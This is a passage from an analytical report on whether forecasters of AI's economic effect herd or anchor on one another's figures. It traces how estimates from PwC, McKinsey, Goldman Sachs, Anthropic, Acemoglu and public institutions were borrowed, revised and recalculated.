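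Allayioti and Garratt first compared each forecaster's figure with the consensus formed at the same time, and found herding in 86% of cases. But forecasters could not have seen that consensus when they submitted their figures. Using an older consensus instead lowered the share to 44%. (The detailed results section puts the two shares at 89% and 46%.) Much of the apparent herding therefore came from assuming that forecasters knew the current consensus.

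| Forecasts | Revision test finds herding, same-time consensus | Revision test finds herding, older consensus | S above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation (Clements) | 74–79% | 57–67% | 82–85% |
| US output growth (Clements) | 62–74% | 34–59% | 71–80% |
| Exchange rates (Allayioti and Garratt) | 86% | 44% | 77% |

The percentages are shares of the tests on individual forecasters, and the ranges cover different forecast horizons. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that currency forecasters either do not herd or tend to anti-herd. They argue that currency strategists attract clients by standing out, whereas economists who forecast growth have more reason to keep their forecasts close to one another's. Clements's objection also weakens the evidence for anti-herding, and Allayioti and Garratt accept that noise may account for part of it.

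Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to separate motives from mistakes by examining how forecasters react to different kinds of news. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too little weight to information that everyone has and too much to her own. Gemmi and Valchev found this pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters but not in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which the public sees only after five years.

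This comparison is the best evidence here that publicity changes what forecasters publish, because the variables are the same and the audience is different. It is not conclusive, because Federal Reserve staff produce one joint forecast, which may contain less individual error regardless of audience. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' real beliefs differ by 20% to 80% less than their published figures do, so forecasters can largely agree even when their published forecasts vary widely.

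### Why the tests do not yet work for AI

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect run to 2030 or later, so researchers cannot yet compare them with outcomes. Even when those dates arrive, statisticians will measure GDP but not what GDP would have been without AI. Two economists could look at the same GDP figure for 2035 and disagree about whether AI had raised it by 1% or 7%.

The test also requires many outcomes to detect herding. Suppose everyone agreed on AI's true contribution in 2035 and it turned out to be above the consensus forecast. Every forecast below the consensus would then be too low, so the share of those forecasts that were too low would be 1. The other share cannot be less than 0, so S would be at least 0.5 even if every forecaster had herded. The same happens if the outcome is below the consensus.

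The revision test can be run without outcomes, but it needs many forecasts from the same person or institution. Clements and the ECB study both required at least ten observations per forecaster. Most publishers of AI forecasts have issued one or two, and an institution that updated its figure twice a year would take about five years to produce enough.

Testing for herding also requires forecasts that measure the same thing. PwC's 2017 figure is a level gain in 2030 and its 2025 figure is cumulative growth to 2035, so the second is not a revision of the first. Only four of the main forecasts for American productivity are comparable, too few for a meaningful consensus.

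### Four signs to look for instead

Without formal tests, readers can look for signs that one forecast depends on another. The strongest sign is a forecaster's statement that an input comes from a named earlier forecast. Readers can then trace that number through the calculation, and any error in it passes into the new result. A figure cited only for comparison is weaker evidence, because it may have had no influence, or the author may have adjusted the calculation until it came close. Neither kind of citation proves herding, because borrowing a good estimate is a sensible way to learn. A missing citation does not prove independence either, since an author can anchor on a number without citing it.

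Forecasts that share inputs can be wrong together. In the task formula, an exposure share that is 20% too high makes every forecast that uses it 20% too high, whatever the forecasters' motives. But shared inputs do not prove that anyone imitated anyone else, or guarantee similar results. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's use the same formula and overlapping workplace studies, yet Aghion and Bunel's is about ten times as large.

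Readers can also check whether estimates cluster by method. If forecasters who multiply task shares get similar figures, and those who reason from electricity and computing agree on different ones, the choice of method probably matters more than individual judgement. A dozen forecasts might then represent only two or three independent opinions. The pattern does not explain why forecasters chose their methods, and some may have picked the one that gave an acceptable answer. With three or four forecasts per method, the clusters may also be accidental.

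The last sign is a headline forecast that changes little as the evidence changes. If forecasters use information efficiently, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from information they already had. A publisher that keeps its figure after its main inputs have moved, or revises it in several small steps in the same direction, may be anchoring on its own earlier number. But changes in the inputs can also cancel out, for example if firms adopt AI faster than expected but save less with it. Often nobody has recalculated the figure and other people are just repeating it, so only a new calculation by the original publisher counts as evidence of anchoring.

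Forecasters who herd or anti-herd publish an estimate that differs from their private one, and none of these signs reveals the private estimate. The nearest public substitute is often the publisher's regular forecast. If a bank's headline figure implies much faster growth than its regular forecast, publicity may have influenced the headline figure. That difference alone does not prove bias, because many headline figures are conditional.

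## Do consultancies, banks and AI companies anchor on headline figures?

PwC's headline forecasts of 2017 (up to $15.7 trillion, or 14%, by 2030) and 2025 (up to 15 percentage points of growth by 2035) both work out to about one percentage point a year, although generative AI arrived between the two and the end date moved by five years. A figure that stays the same when its inputs change is one sign of anchoring. PwC also sells advice on AI, which gives it a commercial reason to keep an impressive figure.

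### PwC's two calculations

PwC recalculated its headline figure for its 2025 study, *Value in motion*. According to the method notes, its economists assume that adopting AI raises productivity by 33% in the best scenario, 17% in the middle one and 1% in the worst. They also assume that for every ten tasks AI takes over, people gain twelve, ten or eight new ones, respectively. A general equilibrium model turns these and other inputs into 15, 8 and 1 percentage points of growth. Both the assumed productivity gain and the resulting growth roughly halve between the best scenario and the middle one, so the headline figure depends largely on the choice of 33%.

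PwC drew these values from a literature review, including a 2023 study of individual firms by Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer. One firm's gain can include customers it takes from rivals, which adds nothing to world output, so a value that is accurate for firms may be too high for a whole economy.

The gains also come from different sources in the two studies. In PwC's 2017 report, *Sizing the prize*, higher productivity accounts for $6.6 trillion of the $15.7 trillion, or about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, and better and more personalised products account for the rest. The 2025 model has no separate input for better products, yet its best case reaches about one percentage point a year. PwC's forecast for productivity gains therefore more than doubled, while the total hardly changed.

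PwC's 2025 estimate also uses a different baseline. It takes a standard long-run projection of world growth and cuts its growth rates by a fifth, because the projection already assumes some progress in AI. The size of the cut is based on a 2011 McKinsey study of the internet's effect on growth. Suppose the standard projection is 3% a year. The cut lowers it to 2.4%, so the economy grows 33% between 2023 and 2035 instead of 43%. Adding PwC's 15 points for AI raises growth to 48%. The economy is then 11% larger than under the reduced baseline but less than 4% larger than under the original projection, a gain of about 0.3 points a year. Anyone who adds the 15 points to an ordinary growth forecast may therefore count part of AI's effect twice. In 2017 PwC made no such cut, and warned that it could not tell how much of AI's effect the historical trend already contained.

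These changes make it unlikely that the team simply repeated the 2017 figure, and the 2025 notes do not list the 2017 report as a reference. But the team must have known the figure, because Anand Rao, PwC's global AI leader and a contact for the 2017 report, is listed among the outside contributors in 2025. The economists also had to choose which end of each published range suited each scenario, so they could have stopped adjusting once the best case was close to the earlier figure.

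Two numbers are too few to distinguish anchoring from coincidence, and coincidence is plausible here. If PwC's best case were equally likely to fall anywhere between half a point and two points a year, it would land within 0.1 points of the 2017 rate about 13% of the time. The bottom of the range, however, fell from 9.8% in the 2018 tests to 1 point in 2025.

PwC's own publicity gives the top of the range more prominence. On one promotional page, PwC says AI "could raise global GDP by 15%", omitting "up to" and presenting percentage points of growth as an increase in the level of GDP. The 1% case appears much further down. Another PwC page puts the best case, after climate damage, at 11%, from $132 trillion to $144 trillion, but that increase is 9%. The 11 makes sense only as percentage points of growth measured from the smaller economy of 2023, which is the unit in the method notes.

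### The trillion-dollar totals

Forecasters who compete for publicity benefit when their forecasts differ from others', so ever larger totals would be one sign of anti-herding. The totals published from 2016 to 2018 do not seem to follow that pattern.

The smallest estimate, $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, came from a 2016 study by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy that Facebook paid for the work. PwC describes this as an increase of much less than 1%. Another consultancy, Accenture (2016), forecast that AI could raise US growth from 2.6% to 4.6% by 2035 and add $8.3 trillion of gross value added, a measure close to GDP.

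Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* puts US output in 2035 at $23.8 trillion without AI and $32.1 trillion with it, a gain of 35%, or an average of 1.6 points a year over 19 years. This average is below the two-point rise in the growth rate because the two-point figure describes an economy that has fully absorbed AI. The estimate is high mainly because Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. Higher TFP accounts for only 3.8 of the 35 points.

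McKinsey's total followed in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. McKinsey forecast about $13 trillion of additional output by 2030, "about 16 percent higher cumulative GDP compared with today", or 1.2 points a year. The 16% looks larger than PwC's 14% because McKinsey compared the gain with the economy of the time, while PwC used the larger economy of 2030. Against PwC's baseline of $114 trillion, McKinsey's $13 trillion is about 11%.

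| Publisher and year | Published figure | Region and end year | Converted | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis Group, 2016 | $1.49–2.95 trillion over ten years | World, about 2026 | 0.2–0.4% of GDP in an average year | PwC |
| Accenture, 2016 | $8.3 trillion | US, 2035 | 35% higher, 1.6 points a year | Purdy and Daugherty |
| PwC, 2017 | $15.7 trillion | World, 2030 | 14% higher, 0.9 points a year | PwC |
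| McKinsey, 2018 | $13 trillion | World, 2030 | 11% above PwC's baseline, 0.9 points a year | ITU |
| PwC, 2025 | Up to 15 points | World, 2035 | About 1 point a year | PwC |

The table leaves out forecasts of market size, such as one by the market research firm IDC, cited by PwC, that AI revenue would reach almost $50 billion by 2020.

McKinsey could have published a higher figure than PwC, but it deducted about $7 trillion for transition costs and other harm, such as lost jobs and business lost to rivals. This reduced its total from about $20 trillion to about $13 trillion. McKinsey's choice doesn't rule out anti-herding, because a forecaster can also stand out by publishing a lower figure or counting something new. PwC, for example, promoted its estimate of gains from better products as largely unexplored territory.

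The firms cite themselves more than they cite one another. Accenture presents its 2017 report on company profits as a sequel to its own 2016 report. McKinsey's summary refers mostly to its own research, and it compares its estimate of 1.2 points with 0.3 for steam engines, 0.4 for robots and 0.6 for information technology. PwC's 2018 technical report compares its results with those of Accenture and McKinsey but doesn't use those results as inputs. The only number that clearly passed from one firm to another is the 20% that PwC took from McKinsey's work on the internet.

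The three world totals from PwC and McKinsey are nonetheless very close, at 0.9 to about 1 point a year. Both firms assumed that companies adopt AI slowly at first and then quickly, which is one piece of common information that could have drawn the figures together. McKinsey may also have stayed close to its own past work. PwC's technical report quotes an earlier McKinsey forecast that automation would add 0.8 to 1.4 points a year over fifty years, and McKinsey's 2018 figure of 1.2 points falls inside that range, although it covers only 12 years.

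### The $15.7 trillion in 2026

PwC called its 2017 total the "size of the economic prize" and told readers not to treat it as a direct estimate of future growth. In the same month, The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) reported without this caveat that GDP "will be 14% higher". PwC's technical report uses the same wording, without "up to", in its comparison with rival studies. Fortune (2019) likewise quoted Accenture's figure of $14 trillion by 2035 as a boost to the global economy, although Accenture's 2016 modelling covered only 12 developed countries.

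Publications such as International Finance still reprint PwC's 2017 figure of $15.7 trillion, but some of its predicted timeline has now passed. PwC expected adoption to speed up around 2021 or 2022 and productivity gains in North America to peak around 2025. In *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), economists at the Canadian bank BMO judge that the effects on the whole economy are still likely to be very modest.

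If AI had added almost nothing by the end of 2026, a 14% gain by 2030 would require 3.3 extra points of growth a year for four years, about three and a half times the rate originally implied. PwC's 14.5% forecast for North America now falls between Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios for the United States in 2030. People who quote the 14% as a safe, established number are therefore predicting a sharp acceleration, probably without knowing it.

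### Goldman Sachs's headline and house forecasts

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs published a headline estimate that AI would add just under 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth. That October its economists put AI into the bank's regular growth forecasts, with much smaller effects. Bloomberg's Christopher Anstey reported that they expected AI to add 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. This brought forecast growth to 2.0% in 2027 and 2.3% in 2034, so the bank expected 1.9% without AI in both years. The forecast boost in 2034 was 0.3 points for the euro area and 0.2 for China, while Japan would get 0.3 by 2033.

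The two numbers are compatible only if most of the boom comes after 2034, or if the economists scaled the boom down for the chance that it never comes. If the American boost rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4 points, AI adds about 2 points to growth in total by 2034, while the headline implies about 15 over the full ten-year boom. The economists' October note gives some support to both explanations, since it warned that firms would take years to adopt AI and that the risks around the estimates were large.

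Goldman's headline figure was unchanged three years later. In June 2026 its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, again spoke of a boost of about 1.5 percentage points a year over a ten-year transition, according to The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth* (2026). The bank's forecast for long-term growth had risen from 1.75% before the pandemic to 2.5%.

This could be anchoring, because the 1.5 figure dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and both the technology and the evidence about it have changed since. But the figure is a forecast for a decade with no fixed start, so nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 could have forced Hatzius to change it. For the same reason, the fact that he kept it isn't evidence that it was right.

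Recent productivity figures do not settle the matter either. Hatzius believes that underlying productivity growth is accelerating, and US output per hour grew 2.8% in the year to early 2026, compared with an average of 2.0% over the past decade. BMO's economists attributed the same rise to several causes, including heavy business investment, workers moving to more productive industries and a surge of new firms. They think AI's contribution is closer to 0.1 percentage points a year than to 1.0.

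The house forecast fits the textbook pattern of anchoring slightly better than the headline does, because it has only been revised upwards, from 1.75% to 2.3% (for 2034) and then to 2.5%. This is a hint at most, since there are only three figures and their horizons do not quite match. AI also does not explain the whole rise, since by 2023 the bank already expected 1.9% without it. If that part has not changed, AI accounts for about 0.6 points of the 2.5%. Those 0.6 points are a better guide to what the bank expects from AI than the 1.5, which applies to a boom already under way.

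### Anthropic's revision

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, a figure BMO reports alongside a gain of 1.1 points in total factor productivity. Anthropic cut its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in January 2026 because its first calculation had overstated the time saved when AI does a task badly.

An anchored forecaster would probably have made a smaller cut, and a company that sells AI had an incentive to keep the higher number. BMO's economists mention that incentive just before they report the cut.

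The episode also shows that a revision test can easily mislead. BMO puts most private-sector estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, so Anthropic started far above the consensus and then moved towards it. The test described earlier would count this as herding, but the published reason for the revision concerns how often Claude succeeds and doesn't involve other people's forecasts.

Even after the cut, Anthropic's estimate was more than three times the top of BMO's range, and the company has not kept lowering its figures. The substantial scenario it published in September 2026 has TFP 3.1% higher by 2030, or about 0.8 points a year. That is below the 1.1 points it estimated in November 2025, but slightly above the 0.6 to 0.7 that the January revision implies if TFP falls in proportion. The scenario is not a forecast, so the comparison shows only what the company considers plausible.

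### What commercial interest explains

A firm that sells AI, or advice on it, benefits when customers believe the gains are large and the time to act is short. In its 2017 report, PwC, which sells such advice, told business leaders that "doing nothing is not a feasible option" and ended by offering them a consultation. It released its 2025 forecast together with a new product for managing AI agents, a list of alliances that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and a redesigned logo. PwC's chief marketing officer and chief commercial officer sat on the study's steering committee. The study's best scenario depends on responsible use of AI, and PwC has a team of specialists in that subject.

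None of this proves that anyone altered a calculation, and PwC published its main assumptions for all three scenarios and a list of the model's weaknesses. The influence is easier to see in what PwC chose to advertise. The scenarios gave 15, 8 and 1, and PwC put the 15 in the title of its press release. Even if the modelling is entirely honest, readers who see only the title will come away with too high a number.

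Commercial interest is much worse at explaining why forecasts differ between publishers. Facebook paid for the smallest of the early totals. BMO, a bank with clients to please, puts AI's effect near 0.1 points a year. The OECD has no AI products to sell, yet its range for American labour productivity reaches 1.3 points, close to Goldman Sachs's headline. Goldman's headline is also about four times the largest boost in its own 2023 house forecast, although the firm had the same clients and incentives for both. The purpose of a forecast seems to matter more than who publishes it.

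The usual defence of commercial forecasters is that clients punish bad forecasts. This has some force for house forecasts, because a bank that gets next year's growth badly wrong will face complaints from investors who relied on its forecast. In the model by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, clients who monitor accuracy likewise discourage forecasters from chasing publicity.

But the defence hardly applies to a total for 2030 in a free report. The readers have paid nothing, the date is years away, and no statistician will measure the baseline. PwC warned in 2017 that the gains it forecast might not show up directly in growth figures. That is true, but it also means that no growth figure could prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic's estimate was easier to correct because part of it rested on how often Claude completed the task, which the company could check.

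## Do public institutions borrow one another's assumptions?

Economists at budget offices, central banks and international bodies usually say where their assumptions come from, so borrowing is easier to trace among them than among consultancies. Much of what they borrow comes from either Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth or the inputs to Acemoglu's 2024 calculation.

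### From Goldman Sachs to the BIS

In 2024 economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, studied how AI might change output and inflation. They assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Cunningham quotes them calling this "in line with plausible estimates in the literature" and traces the figure to Goldman Sachs and to a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The BIS economists put the published estimates at 0.5 to 1.5 points, so they chose the top of the range.

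The Brookings essay also cites Goldman Sachs's projected 7% gain in world GDP, but only for comparison. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek calculate their own figure separately. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%, or 1.7 points a year over ten years. In one scenario they add another point a year for faster innovation. The 30% is assumed rather than measured, so the near agreement between 1.7 and Goldman's 1.5 adds little evidence for either number.

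The 1.5 points also seem to have changed meaning between Goldman and the BIS. Goldman's figure is a gain in labour productivity, whereas the BIS economists write of AI raising TFP in each industry. The size of the BIS result also suggests this change. With unchanged working hours, 1.5 points of extra labour productivity growth would make GDP 16% higher after ten years, but in the BIS model it ends up almost 30% higher. Part of the difference comes from new investment, whose effect a labour productivity figure already includes. The total also grows because industries in the model pass their savings on to their customers.

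Two years later, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) avoided this problem by converting labour productivity estimates to TFP. It assumed that capital earns a third of all income, which reduces Goldman's estimate to about 1 point. If the BIS economists had entered 1 instead of 1.5, and their model had responded in proportion, their projected GDP gain would have been between 18% and 19%.

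The World Bank's first scenario adds 0.6 percentage points a year to world productivity growth from 2026 to 2039, a figure it calls the midpoint of estimates in the literature. A second adds 1 point, and a third repeats the strongest decade of productivity growth on record. The Bank describes all three as illustrative upper bounds, because they give poor countries the same gain as rich ones, while most of the underlying estimates are for the United States. The 0.6 figure adds no new evidence about AI, so counting it as a separate forecast counts the earlier estimates twice.

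### Acemoglu's inputs in later forecasts

The second chain begins with Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by the share profitable to automate, the cost saving and the labour share. In April 2025 economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied it to Europe with his exposure of 19.9%, his profitable share of 23% and his saving of 27%. With a labour share of 0.57, those values give his estimated gain of 0.7%. The IMF's preferred scenario is about 1%, so at least one of its inputs must be higher. The IMF economists also shortened the period from ten years to five because they doubted that the formula captures slower, deeper changes. Together, these changes raise the annual gain to 0.2 percentage points, almost three times Acemoglu's 0.07. The gain is about four times as large in Luxembourg as in Romania, mainly because richer countries have more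 office work.

For the ECB, the economist Antonin Bergeaud kept Acemoglu's framework but made his own estimate of exposure to AI. He used GPT-4 to assess 16,937 tasks in 220 professions, and estimated a TFP gain of 3.5% over ten years in the euro area. He then adjusted for each country's readiness, using an IMF index of AI preparedness and a United Nations index of productive capacity. Either index lowers the gain to 3.1%, and both together lower it to 2.9%, or four times Acemoglu's figure.

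The Penn Wharton Budget Model borrowed only the 23% figure. Its researchers judged that 42% of jobs are exposed to AI, and they multiplied the two figures to estimate that AI will affect roughly 10% of GDP. They assumed that the saving on each task will rise from about 25% to 40% over several decades.

De Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues (2026) at the Bank of Canada took every input for *Assessing global potential output growth* from other people's work. The exposed share came from a 2023 IMF working paper, and they counted all the tasks in which AI replaces labour and half of those in which it assists. They used the midpoints of Aghion and Bunel's ranges for the profitable share and the cost saving, and adjusted the labour share with information from Acemoglu. This gave 0.4 percentage points of extra US TFP growth a year. They then used outside indices to scale this estimate down for other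 regions, so an error in the American inputs would carry over into their forecast for every region.

| Publisher and year | Taken from earlier work | Points a year | What it measures | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2024 | 1.5 points, from Goldman Sachs and the Brookings essay | 2.5 | GDP | Cunningham |
| ECB (Bergeaud), 2024 | Acemoglu's framework | 0.29 | TFP, euro area | Cunningham |
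| IMF, April 2025 | Acemoglu's framework and three of his inputs | 0.2 | Productivity, Europe | Cunningham |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | Profitable share of 23% | 0.15 | TFP, US | Cunningham |
| Bank of Canada, April 2026 | Acemoglu's framework, Aghion and Bunel's midpoints | 0.4 | TFP, US | de Munnik and colleagues |
| World Bank, June 2026 | Midpoint of published estimates | 0.6 | TFP, world (scenario) | World Bank |

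The four forecasts in the Acemoglu family fall between 0.15 and 0.4 points, and the one that starts from Goldman's number is far higher. This clustering suggests that differences between forecasts come more from the choice of source than from independent judgement. It also distorts any average of the literature. Cunningham's compilation of fourteen forecasts has a median of 0.70 points a year when each range is replaced by its midpoint. Leaving out the BIS, whose assumption came from two other entries, lowers the median to 0.55. Leaving out the IMF, the ECB and Penn Wharton as well raises it to 0.92. The entries mix several units, so none of these medians is a usable forecast, but the changes show how much a few borrowed numbers can move a median.

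Forecasters using the same formula have still reached different estimates. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, and later estimates from institutions fall at various points between the two. Herding around one number would have produced a narrower spread.

### How old the shared inputs are

The 27% saving is an average from 2023 studies of customer-service staff and writers, so it describes tools that are now at least three years old. The 19.9% exposure figure is also from 2023, and the 23% profitable share is from the 2024 study of computer vision. IMF economists used all three in 2025 for a forecast that runs to about 2030. If AI tools now save more than the early ones did, every forecast that uses the 27% figure is too low.

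Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested newer tools in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned each to work alone or with one of thirteen language models. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or evaluating suppliers' contracts, which took 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results, and participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for very good work.

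People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, meaning they worked 81% faster, and their grades were 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the coming decade. Workers with AI would then be 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as those without it, a gain of 175%. He put this gain into Acemoglu's formula, multiplying 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, and got a productivity gain of 19.9% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's estimate.

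Most of that increase comes from two changes to the calculation, not from the experiment. The formula uses the fraction by which AI cuts the labour cost of a task, which cannot exceed 1. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64% less per unit of work, so the entry should be 0.64 instead of 1.75. Merali also left out the profitable share, reasoning that running the models costs very little compared with professional wages. The table below applies the corrections one at a time, holding the exposed share at 0.199 and the labour share at 0.57.

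| Version | Profitable share | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| Merali's measured gain | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.2% |
| Merali's projected gain | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.7% |
| Projected gain, Aghion and Bunel's profitable share | 0.50 | 0.64 | 3.6% |
| Projected gain, every exposed task profitable | 1 | 0.64 | 7.2% |
| Merali's published result | 1 | 1.75 | 19.9% |

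Korinek and colleagues' logarithmic measure of savings, another option for gains this large, would put the next-to-last row at 11.5%, still well short of 20%. By itself, replacing the old 27% with Merali's evidence therefore multiplies an Acemoglu-style forecast by 1.7 to 2.4. That correction is substantial, but smaller than the published 20% would give.

The experiment has other weaknesses, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. Half-hour tasks in an online study are a poor substitute for a project that takes a team several weeks, and nobody knows whether the 8% trend will last. The starting point of 81% averages all thirteen models, old and new, so it probably understates what the best ones could do. Merali found no statistically reliable gain on tasks that required several steps with outside software, but his participants had plain chatbots with few tools, so this result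 is weak evidence about current AI agents. Participants' own editing also lowered their grades. The strongest models working alone averaged above 6 out of 7, while people who used those models averaged about 4.3.

### Upward revisions in Washington and Ottawa

According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the US think tank CSIS, CBO first built an AI adjustment into its baseline in February 2026. Goldman Sachs had published its estimate almost three years earlier. CBO's adjustment is 0.1 points a year, which other publications describe variously as GDP, TFP or productivity growth. The page of CBO's report cited in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) shows that it is extra TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy.

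This is also consistent with the effect on GDP, based on their estimates. They estimate that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth in that sector, together with the investment it attracts, makes GDP about 5% higher after a decade. A fifth of that is 1%, which matches CBO's projection, reported by Fortune (2026), that AI will make output 1% higher in 2036.

CBO expects about the same growth in later years as it did in January 2025, because other changes, such as slower labour force growth, offset the gain from AI. Comparing only its overall growth forecasts would therefore not reveal the AI revision.

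Elmendorf, the former CBO director, would assume a bigger boost than 0.1 points, but he gave no figure in his July 2026 interview with The Center Square. In their paper, Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner add 0.5 points to CBO's 0.1 in three scenarios and a full point in a fourth, but decline to assign probabilities to any of them.

The Bank of Canada's staff had already included a modest AI effect in their forecast in 2025. In April 2026 they raised their forecast of the world's potential growth, the fastest rate it can sustain without rising inflation, by about 0.2 percentage points a year for 2026 to 2028. The main reason was a larger boost from AI, which de Munnik and colleagues attribute to better AI, wider adoption and "a growing collection of analysis on its economic implications". The staff therefore changed their forecast partly because of what other economists had published, which makes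 it less independent of earlier forecasts.

CBO and the Bank of Canada still disagree widely about the United States, though they published within about three months of each other and had access to the same studies. CBO estimates 0.1 points for three-quarters of the economy, or about 0.08 points for the whole. The Bank of Canada's estimate is 0.4, five times as large. Its economists are closer to ECB staff on the euro area. They estimate 0.2 points, which they describe as broadly in line with an ECB staff scenario in which firms adopt AI slowly. ECB staff get 0.3 to 0.4 points if adoption is fast.

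### A survey of five groups

Published forecasts show little about what individual economists expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them directly between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

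Everyone forecast US growth as they actually expected it, then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth, combining the two AI groups as Karger and colleagues do.

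| Group | Expected, 2025–2029 | Expected, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups' growth forecasts for the years to 2029 are nearly identical, and the study's abstract rounds them all to 2.5%. Karger and colleagues raise the possibility that this agreement comes from anchoring, because the survey page prominently displayed past growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. The agreement could also hide considerable uncertainty. Combining the economists' separate ranges gives a one-in-ten chance of growth below 0.7% and the same chance of growth above 4.6%.

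People who work on AI disagree with economists about the longer run, most of all in the rapid scenario, where they expect 5.3% growth by the late 2040s and economists expect 3.5%. If the two groups shared an anchor, these forecasts would be closer together too. Still, 5.3% is far below the 18% a year that Korinek and Donghyun Suh obtained in 2024 from a model in which machines take over all work within twenty years.

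### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that forecasts vary mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much less because of differences over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people. Karger and colleagues use their survey to argue the opposite.

Their method divides the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts. Two come from each economist's own uncertainty, with 78.7% of the spread due to uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario and 4.9% to uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The other two come from disagreement between economists, with 16.1% due to expecting different growth in the same scenario and only 0.3% to expecting different scenarios. By this measure, 98% of the disagreement concerns AI's economic effects.

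That figure is too high, because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, whose probabilities economists disagree about most. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%, but the chance of rapid progress only from 7% to 20%. Growth is 0.6 points higher under the moderate scenario than under the slow one, so economists who disagree about which is likelier will forecast different growth, and the method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. The spread in the probability of slow progress implies a standard deviation of about 0.3. Multiplying that by the 0.6-point gap gives about 0.2 points of growth, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for all disagreement within scenarios. The ratio of the variances is about a tenth, so by this rough correction about a tenth of the disagreement within scenarios is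 misclassified and most of it is still economic.

Other evidence supports Karger and colleagues. A separate panel they surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress more likely than the main sample had, but forecast about the same growth. The economists' written explanations also emphasize slow adoption, with comparisons to electricity and personal computers, and shortages of energy and chips. But anchoring on past growth could also keep growth forecasts similar when views of AI differ, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

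The forecasters Cunningham compares also differ from the people surveyed. His fourteen forecasts include the 18% from Korinek and Suh and the 30% from Epoch AI, whose models assume that AI will eventually do all or nearly all work. Hardly anyone in the survey holds such views, and its most extreme scenario may be too mild for those who do. At the top of the published range, assumptions about AI's abilities probably do matter most, as Cunningham argues. They explain much less of the gap between forecasts of 0.1 and 1.3 points, where forecasters disagree about which tasks count as exposed, how many are worth automating and how fast firms will change.

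### What institutions publish and what economists expect

The borrowing described so far doesn't prove herding, because an economist can honestly believe a number she found in someone else's paper. For a more direct comparison, Karger and colleagues set their surveyed economists' 2.5% forecast beside nine published forecasts of US growth for roughly the same years. Eight of the nine, including those of CBO, the IMF, the OECD and Goldman Sachs, are between 1.9% and 2.1%. Only the White House budget office's forecast, at 2.8%, is higher than the economists'.

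The economists' median forecast for the slow scenario is 2.0%, in the middle of that narrow band, although they give slow progress only a 39% chance. Most institutions' house forecasts therefore look like what the surveyed economists would expect if AI progressed slowly. This is the closest the evidence comes to suggesting that institutions publish forecasts lower than what economists believe.

There are more ordinary explanations, though. The survey's economists do not write the institutions' forecasts, and most of them study AI, technology or growth. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Several of the nine forecasts date from 2025, before CBO had included AI at all, and some measure potential growth instead of expected growth. Elmendorf left CBO more than a decade ago, so his opinion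 does not show what its current staff think. Bank of Canada economists can disagree openly, because they publish research under their own names that may "challenge prevailing views" there.

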